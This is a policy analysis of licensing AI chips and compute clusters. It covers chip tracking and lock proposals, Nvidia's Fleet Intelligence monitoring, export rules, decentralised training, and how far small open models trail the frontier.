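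According to the Semafor report, former congressional staffers said Nvidia had given a quite different account in 2025, claiming that locating chips would need entirely new technology and that smugglers could easily fake the results. Both accounts could be accurate if Nvidia's engineers made progress in between, or if Foster asked whether the company could build tracking and the staffers asked whether it could prevent cheating. A written technical assessment from Nvidia would help settle this.

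Opponents also object on more practical grounds that some data centres are "air-gapped", meaning that their owners keep them off the internet, so their chips cannot answer a remote server. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill doesn't prescribe a technology and would let such sites use periodic audits. Audits make compliance possible but give up some of the advantages of automation. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that signals from the chip were the cheapest of the options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

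None of this evidence shows that an operating licence is feasible, because a lock also has to withstand attempts by the chip's owner to bypass it. SIA's complaint that the technology is untested is questionable for tracking but accurate for locks, which nobody has demonstrated on a data-centre GPU.

### Permission to use a computer

Civil-liberties and open-source advocates object to the principle of licensing as well as its risks. A computer is a general-purpose tool, and they believe its owner should be free to run any lawful program without official permission. Montana wrote this idea into state law in 2025 as a "right to compute". Normally the government has to show that someone has misused a machine, but licensing requires the owner to satisfy the government beforehand, and a refusal can prevent harmless work as well as dangerous work.

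The burden could be particularly heavy for people who adapt freely available AI models. A large developer has lawyers and compliance staff to apply for licences, but a volunteer project or small university group may have neither. Chip licences would also give officials an indirect way to restrict the use of a freely available model they disapproved of.

Nvidia makes a narrower argument about consent. It doesn't object to optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone. But it compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the customer shouldn't be driving.

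Supporters of licensing usually reply that hardly anyone owns the chips in question. Laptops and phones would not need a licence, and governments already require licences for other powerful equipment, such as aircraft and radio transmitters. Licensing only large clusters would also exempt small research groups.

That reply becomes less reassuring as ordinary hardware improves. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, above the 4,800 threshold in the 2023 export rule. A licensing law with the same threshold would have covered this consumer product. Lawmakers could exclude consumer hardware, as the draft Chip Security Act does, but they would then have to prevent companies from filling data centres with gaming cards.

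A simple location check raises fewer concerns about liberty. According to rebuilding.tech, the timing method places a chip only within tens to hundreds of miles and reveals nothing about what the chip is doing. The check is still compulsory, which will matter to anyone who objects on principle, but the owner doesn't need permission to use the chip.

### More enforcement and more testing

Some opponents would rather the government enforced the existing rules better. Dataquest's article proposes more money and staff for BIS instead of tracking requirements. Trade associations also want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to study whether any mechanism is feasible before Congress makes it compulsory.

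The case for relying on ordinary enforcement is stronger if there is little smuggling. In October 2026 Nvidia described the known diversion of American chips as insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, in which the chips came "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). That explanation makes it hard to argue that checks on the first buyer are enough.

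More inspectors could help with chips already in use as well as new ones, and would not require a lock. But inspections can fail. In 2026 American prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the alleged scheme used dummy server shells and moved the real machines on after inspections. An inspector who later discovered the deception could not stop the missing servers from running, whereas a regulator with operating licences could. A feasibility study could show whether a lock is worth requiring, but it gives the government no control while it is under way.

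### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own alternative is Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that it announced in December 2025. A customer installs a small open-source program on its servers. The program collects data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the customer can view all of its sites together or examine a single server. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, lists what it reports:

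- the location of each GPU;
- temperature, power use and hardware faults;
- how heavily the customer is using each GPU, its memory and its connections to other chips;
- whether servers have matching software and settings.

This is far more information than a timing check needs. Most of it helps operators run their data centres efficiently, which was the product's original purpose. The software estimates location partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it works on Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, and on the last two it can also prove cryptographically that the components are genuine and their configuration is intact. The H100 is a Hopper chip, so it lacks this additional check.

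Fleet Intelligence can only read data, so it cannot disable a GPU or change how it works. Customers can audit the program because its code is public. Jacobs thought it was unlikely to do much against smuggling as long as customers could decline to use it.

Nvidia has since made the software harder to decline. During 2026 it reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, which get preferred access to its chips. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware) outside the United States. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that customers will use it to verify their chips' identity and location in BIS audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*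 reports that the company will also check customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia has not given a start date for the announced requirement or said which generations of chips it covers. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that the company has not disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedures. A group of 100,000 GPUs is also not a test at global scale, since trade associations say a mandate would have to deal with tens of millions of chips and servers.

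Suppose a neocloud in Thailand buys 5,000 GPUs and secretly sells 1,000 of them. Fleet Intelligence would report 4,000, and Nvidia could notice the gap by checking its sales records. But the neocloud might claim that the other 1,000 were in storage, and someone would have to check in person. The new owner would have no reason to install the Fleet Intelligence software, and the chips would work without it. If the chips needed an operating licence to run, they would stop within weeks unless somebody deceived the regulator or broke the lock.

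Nvidia's main sanction is to refuse further sales, but a determined customer may be able to buy elsewhere. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under US criminal investigation, in June 2025. Freedom Bunker reports that Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors that November. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang says Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. If the trade records are accurate, though, Megaspeed still obtained new hardware after direct sales ended.

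A chip's location also does not show who is using it, as TecnoAndroid points out. Nvidia says it will apply the November remote-access rule worldwide, and it backs legislation to give the rule explicit authority. By December 2026, the company therefore did not oppose all mandatory licensing, since it accepted government licences for certain customers' access.

### Lighter export rules for more secure chips

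Conditional export rules would reward chip makers for adding security features instead of ordering them to. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote the rebuilding.tech proposal. He thinks requiring security features on every exported chip could backfire by forcing companies to use mechanisms that are not commercially ready, but he considers a requirement reasonable for timing-based location checks.

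Burga's plan would have changed a licence exception in the AI Diffusion Rule that allowed a company in a partly restricted country to receive about 1,700 H100s a year without an export licence. He would have lowered the limit to about 200 in places where he saw a high risk of smuggling, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with a new "High Security" certificate. A smuggler who wanted 10,000 uncertified H100s in a year would then have needed 50 shell companies instead of six.

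To get the certificate, a chip maker would have to convince BIS of one of two things. Either BIS could regularly verify that the chip had not moved to a prohibited country, or the chip could be made much less useful for prohibited work, for example through an operating licence or slower connections. Either feature would have to be hard to remove. BIS would approve each chip model once, not each shipment, and could withdraw the certificate if someone found a way round the protection. Chip makers could apply on the basis of location checks 60 days after the rule appeared, and on the basis of performance limits after ten months.

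Burga's precedent is a 2016 change to the export regulations that exempted sensitive data from normal restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. The large American cloud companies now advertise services that meet the standard. But encryption was already a mature technology in 2016, so this success is better evidence about the prospects for location checks than for chip locks.

The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so the reward would have to take a different form today. BIS could, for instance, relax its new licence requirement for Malaysia, Thailand and the other three countries when the chips are certified. Burga would not extend such exemptions to China or Russia, because a state might defeat the protection.

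Some of the opponents' objections would be much weaker under this approach. A company that considered locks dangerous could leave them out and accept tighter export limits, and foreign customers could choose between the two kinds of chip. Domestic users would need no permission. But a maker could also ignore the offer or qualify with location checks alone, and in either case officials would still be unable to stop a stolen chip. The incentive also applies only to new exports, so it would not cover chips already in use or hardware that never leaves the United States. A mandatory legal licence could cover both, and under an operating licence chips could also be stopped remotely if their hardware supported it.

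## What each approach would catch and miss

Whether to license chips or clusters depends largely on how much harm models on hardware below the cluster threshold could cause or assist, such as breaking into computer systems or designing a pathogen. A government can leave small machines alone if only the largest clusters can produce and run models capable of such serious harm. But if a model that fits on one accelerator can do similar damage, a cluster licence will miss most of the machines that could run it.

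### Coverage by size of machine

The table shows what six sizes of machine can train and run. The training column assumes 16-bit calculations at 40% of peak speed for nine months. I chose nine months because Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that longer runs are not economically worthwhile. The hypothetical cluster licence would apply to any owner with more than 12 million TPP, the figure the November rule uses for customers from restricted countries.

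| Hardware | Could train from scratch | Could run | Chip licence? | Cluster licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card (RTX 5090) | 1 billion parameters on 330 billion tokens (2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations) | about 30 billion parameters, compressed to 8 bits or fewer | no, if consumer cards are exempt | no |
| One H100 | 1.5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens (9 × 10<sup>21</sup>) | about 30 billion parameters at 16 bits | yes | no |
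| Server with eight H100s | 10 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens (7 × 10<sup>22</sup>) | about 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits | yes | no |
| Rack of 72 Rubin GPUs | 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (3 × 10<sup>24</sup>) | 18 copies of Mistral Large 4 | yes | no, at about 10 million TPP |
| 750 H100s | 70 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens (7 × 10<sup>24</sup>) | 46 copies of Mistral Large 4 | yes | only just missed (758 would exceed the limit) |
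| 100,000 H100s | a frontier model, with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month | 6,250 copies of Mistral Large 4 | yes | yes |

A "yes" for the chip licence assumes that the chip has a working lock or the owner obeys a legal duty to get a licence. Neither approach would cover the gaming card.

The largest machine in the table can do nearly 500,000 times as much training as the smallest. But even an eight-chip server can run a compressed model with a trillion parameters, and bigger machines mostly run more copies of it. A cluster threshold is therefore a good way to identify who can train a frontier model, but much less useful for identifying who can use one.

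Adapting a finished model also takes far less hardware than training one from scratch. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026) tested models as assistants in public-transport kiosks, including one with 4 billion parameters adapted for the job. Nine adaptation runs took 9.4 hours in total on one consumer graphics card. The small model scored 91.3 on the core tests, slightly above two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (90.6 and 90.0), though it trailed both on the overall score. The task was narrow and harmless, but specialising a model for a harmful task might also take very little hardware.

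### How far small models trail the frontier

Models that run on one gaming card were about 6 to 12 months behind the best models in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which compared scores on several benchmarks. Its example of a top gaming card was the RTX 5090 (under $2,500). On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier, and by July xAI's Grok 4 had reached 87%. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

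Newer results suggest a similar lag. *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, April 2026) compared models on an index that combines several tests. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, the same as GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, about eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39 and matched GPT-5 at its low setting. Both models fit on one H100 at 16 bits, and a compressed version can run on a MacBook. The previous Gemma model, from March 2025, scored 10, although it lacked a reasoning mode.

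Models that run on a single accelerator can follow the frontier at a steady lag without closing the gap. In April 2026 the best models on the index scored 57, 15 points above Qwen3.5 27B, and developers have released stronger ones since. With a lag of eight months, a single accelerator will next year run models as capable as today's best, but the frontier will have advanced by then.

The size of the gap also depends on the skill. The two small models did much worse than GPT-5 on Artificial Analysis's test of recalling facts and avoiding invented answers, with Qwen3.5 27B scoring −42 and Gemma 4 31B −45, compared with −10 for GPT-5. A model with fewer parameters has less room to store facts, and longer reasoning can't make up for that. But Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 by 55 to 46 on tasks that require acting over several steps. Small models might therefore become useful for routine computer intrusion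 sooner than for work that needs specialist scientific knowledge, though a model with internet access could look some of that knowledge up.

*AgentFloor* (2026) tested 17 models on using software tools, in six tiers of difficulty. Gemma 4 26B, a small model, performed about as well as the frontier model GPT-5 on most tiers but worse on the hardest, which requires long sequences of actions. GPT-5 was also far from reliable on that tier, and both models failed all five attempts at one of its tasks. If the most serious harms require long, independent work, small models may be further behind than their overall scores suggest.

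The best open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the parameters, are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A US government comparison is less reassuring for open-model developers. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared the best American and Chinese models in five domains and found that the Chinese models were falling further behind. The two results come from different tests and groups of models, so both could be right.

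Most of these open models are too large to run on one accelerator. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which describes a university's help chatbot, says Kimi K3, GLM 5 and DeepSeek V4 are out of reach for most institutions. Running them requires at least one server, which a chip licence would cover but a cluster licence usually would not.

None of the evidence above measures dangerous capability directly. But it does suggest that a government that judged a new frontier model dangerous should expect a model of similar general ability to run on one accelerator within roughly a year, unless developers chose not to release one.

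### Small models still need clusters to train

Cluster licensing could still govern how small models are made. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens to train Qwen3, the generation before Qwen3.5. If it used the same amount for a model with 27 billion parameters, the training took:

6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

A cluster of 758 H100s would need about 225 days for this. A threshold of 12 million TPP would therefore affect most developers who wanted to make such a model in a reasonable time, but a threshold as high as Executive Order 14110's, about 50,500 H100s, would not.

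Better methods will gradually reduce the hardware a developer needs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates of how quickly training compute falls for a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI says it halves about every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly improvement at about threefold.

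Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today and efficiency improves threefold a year. The owner of 750 H100s, who can perform about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in nine months, could train an equivalent model about two and a half years from now. The owner of one eight-chip server would have to wait about six and a half years. These estimates assume that progress continues at the same rate and applies equally to small machines, neither of which is certain.

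*The Price of Progress* finds that the price of using a model that reaches a given benchmark score has also fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because of competition and better chips.

A regulator would have to keep lowering a cluster threshold to catch the same capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a developer reaches a known level of performance with less computing than before. Each reduction would bring in more small companies and universities, so cluster licensing would gradually lose its main attraction, which is that most people never have to think about it.

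### Training across separate sites

A cluster licence would also cover less if developers no longer needed a cluster. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that link their own data centres and communities that pool computers over the internet. Linking data centres mainly affects how a law defines a cluster, while pooling computers could leave a regulator without any large site to license.

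#### Companies with several data centres

Researchers have greatly reduced how often separate sites need to communicate during training. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with those of the other sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) tested a newer version with eight groups of chips, which trained at about the same speed whether they were in one data centre or spread across several. Conventional training, which exchanges data after every step, was more than 10 to 20 times slower when the groups were apart.

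*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a trial that used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The sites used 236 times less bandwidth than conventional training would have needed, and the finished model scored as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre. A model of that size is small, however, so the trial doesn't prove that the method works equally well for a frontier model.

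Companies may not need to split training across distant sites soon. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that developers will first build single sites of several gigawatts. Even the dozen sites would average more than 800 megawatts each, which would make them hard to overlook. A cluster licence could cover such a run by counting linked sites together, as the November rule does.

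#### Volunteers on the internet

In March 2025 Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported the view that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible, because the internet was too slow and unreliable. Two projects made substantial progress in 2026, but both remained far below the frontier.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest training run spread over the internet. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators could join. Participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold before exchanging them, and a validator scored each contribution so that faulty or dishonest ones could not spoil the model. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but did slightly worse on several other tests.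 LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so although this is a good result for the training method, the model is not strong by 2026 standards.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used much more modest equipment. Their run used 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards and home or office internet connections. They divided the model's layers into seven stages and gave each machine only one, so no participant needed enough memory for the whole model. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40 days of training.

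The Agora run produced 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a comparable system of H100s in one place. Training a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes about 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which about 19 H100s could perform in the 40 days the run took. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that ordinary computers can train a model together than that they can replace a large cluster.

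The table compares four training runs conducted over the internet with the reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in Executive Order 14110. The first three columns come from the projects' reports and Lidin and colleagues. The operation counts use the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Fraction of 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
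| Pluralis-8B (the Agora run) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1/3,900 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1/1,700 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1/350 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1/210 |

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest internet training runs used about a thousandth of the computing that frontier models did, but that their computing had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

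Spreading out the work also has a price. In one set of experiments with DiLoCo, dividing the work among eight groups had the same effect on the model as losing a third of the computing. If the penalty keeps growing at the same rate, then for *n* groups the extra computing needed is roughly:

penalty ≈ *n*<sup>0.195</sup>

By this estimate, training across 8 groups would take 1.5 times as many operations as training an equally good model on a single cluster, and a network of 10,000 computers would take about six times as many. This is a long extrapolation, and later methods may do better.

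Epoch AI thinks the harder problem is finding enough computers. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, twice the EU AI Act's threshold. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, which is worth about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. But people contribute to Bitcoin because it pays them, and an AI project would have to offer something comparable. Epoch AI concludes that internet training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, but that governments can't rely on large data centres alone to regulate smaller models, which could be trained over the internet.

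Both kinds of licence would be hard to apply to these projects. Under a threshold of 12 million TPP, a Covenant participant with a single eight-chip server would not need a licence, because the server amounts to only about 18 H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft treaty would cover such a server because its limit is 16 H100-equivalents. Operating licences would work on the B200s if those chips had locks, but not on most of the hardware in the Agora run. Regulators could still approach Pluralis, the company behind Agora, which ran a gatekeeping service that admitted each machine.

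### The installed base

Chip locks miss accelerators already sold, except any that can accept a firmware lock. Epoch AI put the world's stock at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, counting chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The largest data centres each had about 300,000, less than 2% of the total.

New chips could quickly overtake this stock in computing power. Measured by TPP, about 1.8 million Rubin GPUs would equal all 15.7 million H100-equivalents. New chips would take much longer to outnumber the old ones, which matters if a regulator has to inspect or register each chip.

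The share of computing without a lock would depend on how fast the total grows. If the total multiplies by *g* each year, every new chip has a lock and owners keep all their old chips, then after *t* years:

unlocked share = 1 ÷ *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

If the total doubled every year, half of it would be unlocked after one year and about 6% after four. The unlocked share after four years would be 20% if the total grew by 50% a year and about 1% if it tripled each year. Ansari and Petrie and Aarne estimate that new hardware would take about four years to become widespread, which is plausible if growth stays fast but optimistic if it slows.

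A falling share of unlocked chips can be misleading, because the old chips would still work. The stock at the end of 2025 was equal to about 540 clusters of 29,000 H100s, each large enough to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days. The unlocked stock will also keep growing until locks are ready. If the total doubles every year and manufacturers start fitting adequately protected locks in mid-2028, the early end of the CNAS estimate, owners will by then have nearly 90 million unlocked H100-equivalents.

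Old chips become less useful for frontier training as they break down and use more electricity than newer ones for the same work. They are therefore less of a problem if the danger comes from frontier models. But if a model that is dangerous in 2028 can run on a single H100, it will still run on one in 2032, however many newer chips have locks.

Legal licences could cover the old accelerators in large data centres, but a government would have more trouble with chips that their owners sell off in small lots.

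### Chips from outside the scheme

An American law could require locks on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google, but not on chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026.

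An Ascend 910C has roughly 80% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, so 200,000 of them would equal about 160,000 H100s, or 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and 600,000 would equal about 3%. The 200,000 figure is an official's estimate and the 600,000 figure is a reported plan, so neither is a count of finished chips. Kessler, the official, was also defending export controls, which gave him a reason to emphasise how little Huawei could produce.

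Even at the lower figure of 160,000 H100-equivalents, Huawei's customers could build five clusters of 29,000, each capable of frontier training if the chips' connections and software worked well enough. The same number of chips would make little difference to a scheme meant to control everyday use of AI around the world. Chinese production therefore weakens an American lock most when the aim is to stop a state or a large company from reaching the frontier.

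The gap would widen if Huawei made enough chips to sell many abroad, because buyers who disliked American locks would have an alternative. Other governments could ban unlocked chips or require licences for clusters built from any company's chips, since they can count a Huawei chip's TPP as easily as an Nvidia chip's. Inside China, neither kind of licence would work without the Chinese government's agreement.

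### Training and use

Licensing the training of a model gives a government some say before the model exists. The government can require safety tests, ask who will have access to the weights, or refuse permission. Al Ramiah and colleagues design their pause for this stage because they want to prevent dangerous models rather than manage them afterwards.

Once a model's weights are released, a regulator can't use a cluster licence to recall them. A model with 27 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each is a 54 GB file, which fits on a portable drive. If a developer publishes the file or a thief leaks it, closing the original cluster doesn't affect the copies. The regulator can still restrict people who want to run thousands of copies at once, since they need a large cluster of their own, but not someone who needs only one copy.

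A government could instead try to license model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, so it would not have stopped anyone from publishing an open model's weights. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

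Operating licences could affect how a model is used after its release. If investigators found a company using a published model to attack banks, the regulator could stop renewing the licences for its accelerators. The company would then have to find unlocked chips or break the lock. But withholding the licences would stop all the owner's work on those chips, because Petrie's licence contains no information about what the chip calculates. If the attackers rented their chips, the regulator would have to withhold the cloud company's licences, which might also cut off its other customers. A flexHEG could be more selective, for instance by allowing only models that an authority had signed, but it would be much harder to build.

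Operating licences would also do nothing about small models on consumer hardware. Qwen3.5 27B takes up about 27 GB at 8 bits and an RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so the model just fits. Anyone refused a licence for an H100 could run the same model, more slowly, on an exempt gaming card.

The line between training and use is also blurring. Developers now improve many models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. Generating the attempts is the same kind of work as using the model, and it requires much less communication between machines than ordinary training does. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a project that coordinated more than 800 machines to improve a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. A licence that applied only to large, tightly connected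 training clusters would miss most of that work.

A regulator could try to identify AI training from signals such as a data centre's power consumption and network traffic. Ansari reports that software using such signals has recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those tests took place in data centres whose operators cooperated, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across several providers. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works against someone trying to disguise training.

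### Which findings would favour each approach

Much depends on whether small models eventually become dangerous enough that the frontier's lead no longer matters. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer with a fixed budget to one whose spending grows exponentially, where both benefit from better chips and methods. It proves that the performance gap eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap generally disappears only if performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, where *C* is the amount of training compute. That is extremely slow growth, so the frontier keeps its lead on most such measures.

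The same two models can look as though they are converging or diverging, depending on the measure. By Fogelson and colleagues' estimate, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Suppose both developers start with an error rate of 10%, better chips and methods give each of them four times as much effective computing every year, and the richer one also multiplies its spending by five annually:

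| | Fixed budget | Growing budget | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 5.3% | 2.5% | 2.8 points | 2 to 1 |
| After 12 years | 0.77% | 0.04% | 0.7 points | 20 to 1 |

The difference matters most for harmful tasks of fixed difficulty, such as correctly following a known procedure. The cheaper model will eventually be good enough to do them, and its remaining errors won't prevent harm. The ratio may matter more in a contest, such as attacking software whose owners defend it with the latest models, and there the frontier developer could have a lasting advantage.

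Cluster licensing would be the better choice if the most serious dangers are of the competitive kind, or require long tasks on which small models remain weak. Evidence that training runs over the internet had stopped growing well short of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would strengthen the case. Governments would learn more about what small open models can do by testing them on realistic cyber and biological tasks every few months than from general benchmarks.

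Chip licensing has an advantage over cluster licensing only if dangerous models are too large for a gaming card but small enough to run below the cluster threshold. The biggest open-weight models are in that range now, since they need at least one server. Supporters would have a stronger case if tests showed that those models could cause serious harm and that compressed or smaller versions could not. They would also need new locked chips to replace old ones quickly, and Chinese chip exports to stay low.

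If small models on gaming cards prove dangerous, neither approach will be enough. Fogelson and colleagues expect governments might need cooperation from very many people, or enforcement in hardware, which would take new technology and considerable political will. Extending locks to consumer cards would bring millions of ordinary owners into the scheme and revive the strongest objections about liberty. A government that rejected this would have to rely on licensing the clusters that train such models, restricting the release of their weights, and using the months before small models catch up to prepare defences.

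## Who would hold the licences and the keys

A government that licenses computing hardware decides which companies may build and run large AI systems. If it uses operating licences, whoever holds the signing key can also stop other people's chips from running. Very few people could end up holding either power.

### Owners, operators and tenants

Who has to apply depends largely on whether the licence covers chips, a site or a training run. The owner of the chips would normally need the chip licence, and the company that runs the data centre would need the site licence. For a training run, the developer, who is often a tenant, would need the licence. Under the November rule, whether a licence is required depends on the tenant's parent company, but the supplier or the operator has to get it.

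Chip owners and AI developers are often different companies, because two of the leading developers own hardly any chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Under a chip licensing system, Oracle would apply for the licence for the chips it rents to OpenAI, and a regulator worried about OpenAI's next model would have to act through Oracle.

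A chip licence would have few large applicants. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Licensing the biggest sites would cover much less computing power. More than 60 very large data centres accounted for about 27% of the deployed total in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Some of those were still under construction, so the share running in them was presumably smaller.

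A licence for developers would cover a different part of the total. The table uses estimates for five leading developers in December 2025, taken from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
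| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | mostly Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | mostly its own |

The top developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 39% of the 15.7 million in the world at the time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* likewise concludes that they probably used less than half. Much of the rest is used to rank posts, choose advertisements or serve other cloud customers. Google and Meta would need chip licences for all of that work, but not frontier-training licences.

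"Owner" is also harder to define in law than in a data set. Epoch AI attributes chips informally and notes that outside investors own part of some data centres through joint ventures. US export rules avoid some of this difficulty by basing a buyer's status on its ultimate parent company, wherever the buyer itself is. According to *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, even Volvo would have counted as Chinese under the January 2025 rule because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it.

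Host countries may also want a say. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. An American cloud company in Malaysia could therefore have to answer to two governments for the same chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most detailed plan so far for sharing out AI chips is the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the last week of the Biden administration. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but most of its requirements did not apply until 15 May, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditing office. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the administration did not want to "offshore this critical technology" and wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails".

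The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 allies (Tier 1) could import chips into any of those countries without a quota. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau, were in Tier 3 and could get almost no chips. All other countries, including India, Malaysia and Singapore, were in Tier 2, which had four main routes for getting chips. The figures come from Patel and colleagues.

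| Route into a Tier 2 country | Limit |
|---|---|
| Small order, without a licence | about 1,700 H100-equivalents per customer per year |
| Ordinary licence | a national quota of about 50,000 for 2025–2027, or 100,000 if the government signed a security agreement with the US |
| Operator approved for one country | up to about 320,000 in that country, phased in |
| Operator approved worldwide | 7% of the company's own total in any one Tier 2 country, and 25% in all of them together |

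Small orders and orders from approved operators did not count against the national quota. Only companies from Tier 1 countries could get worldwide approval, and American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

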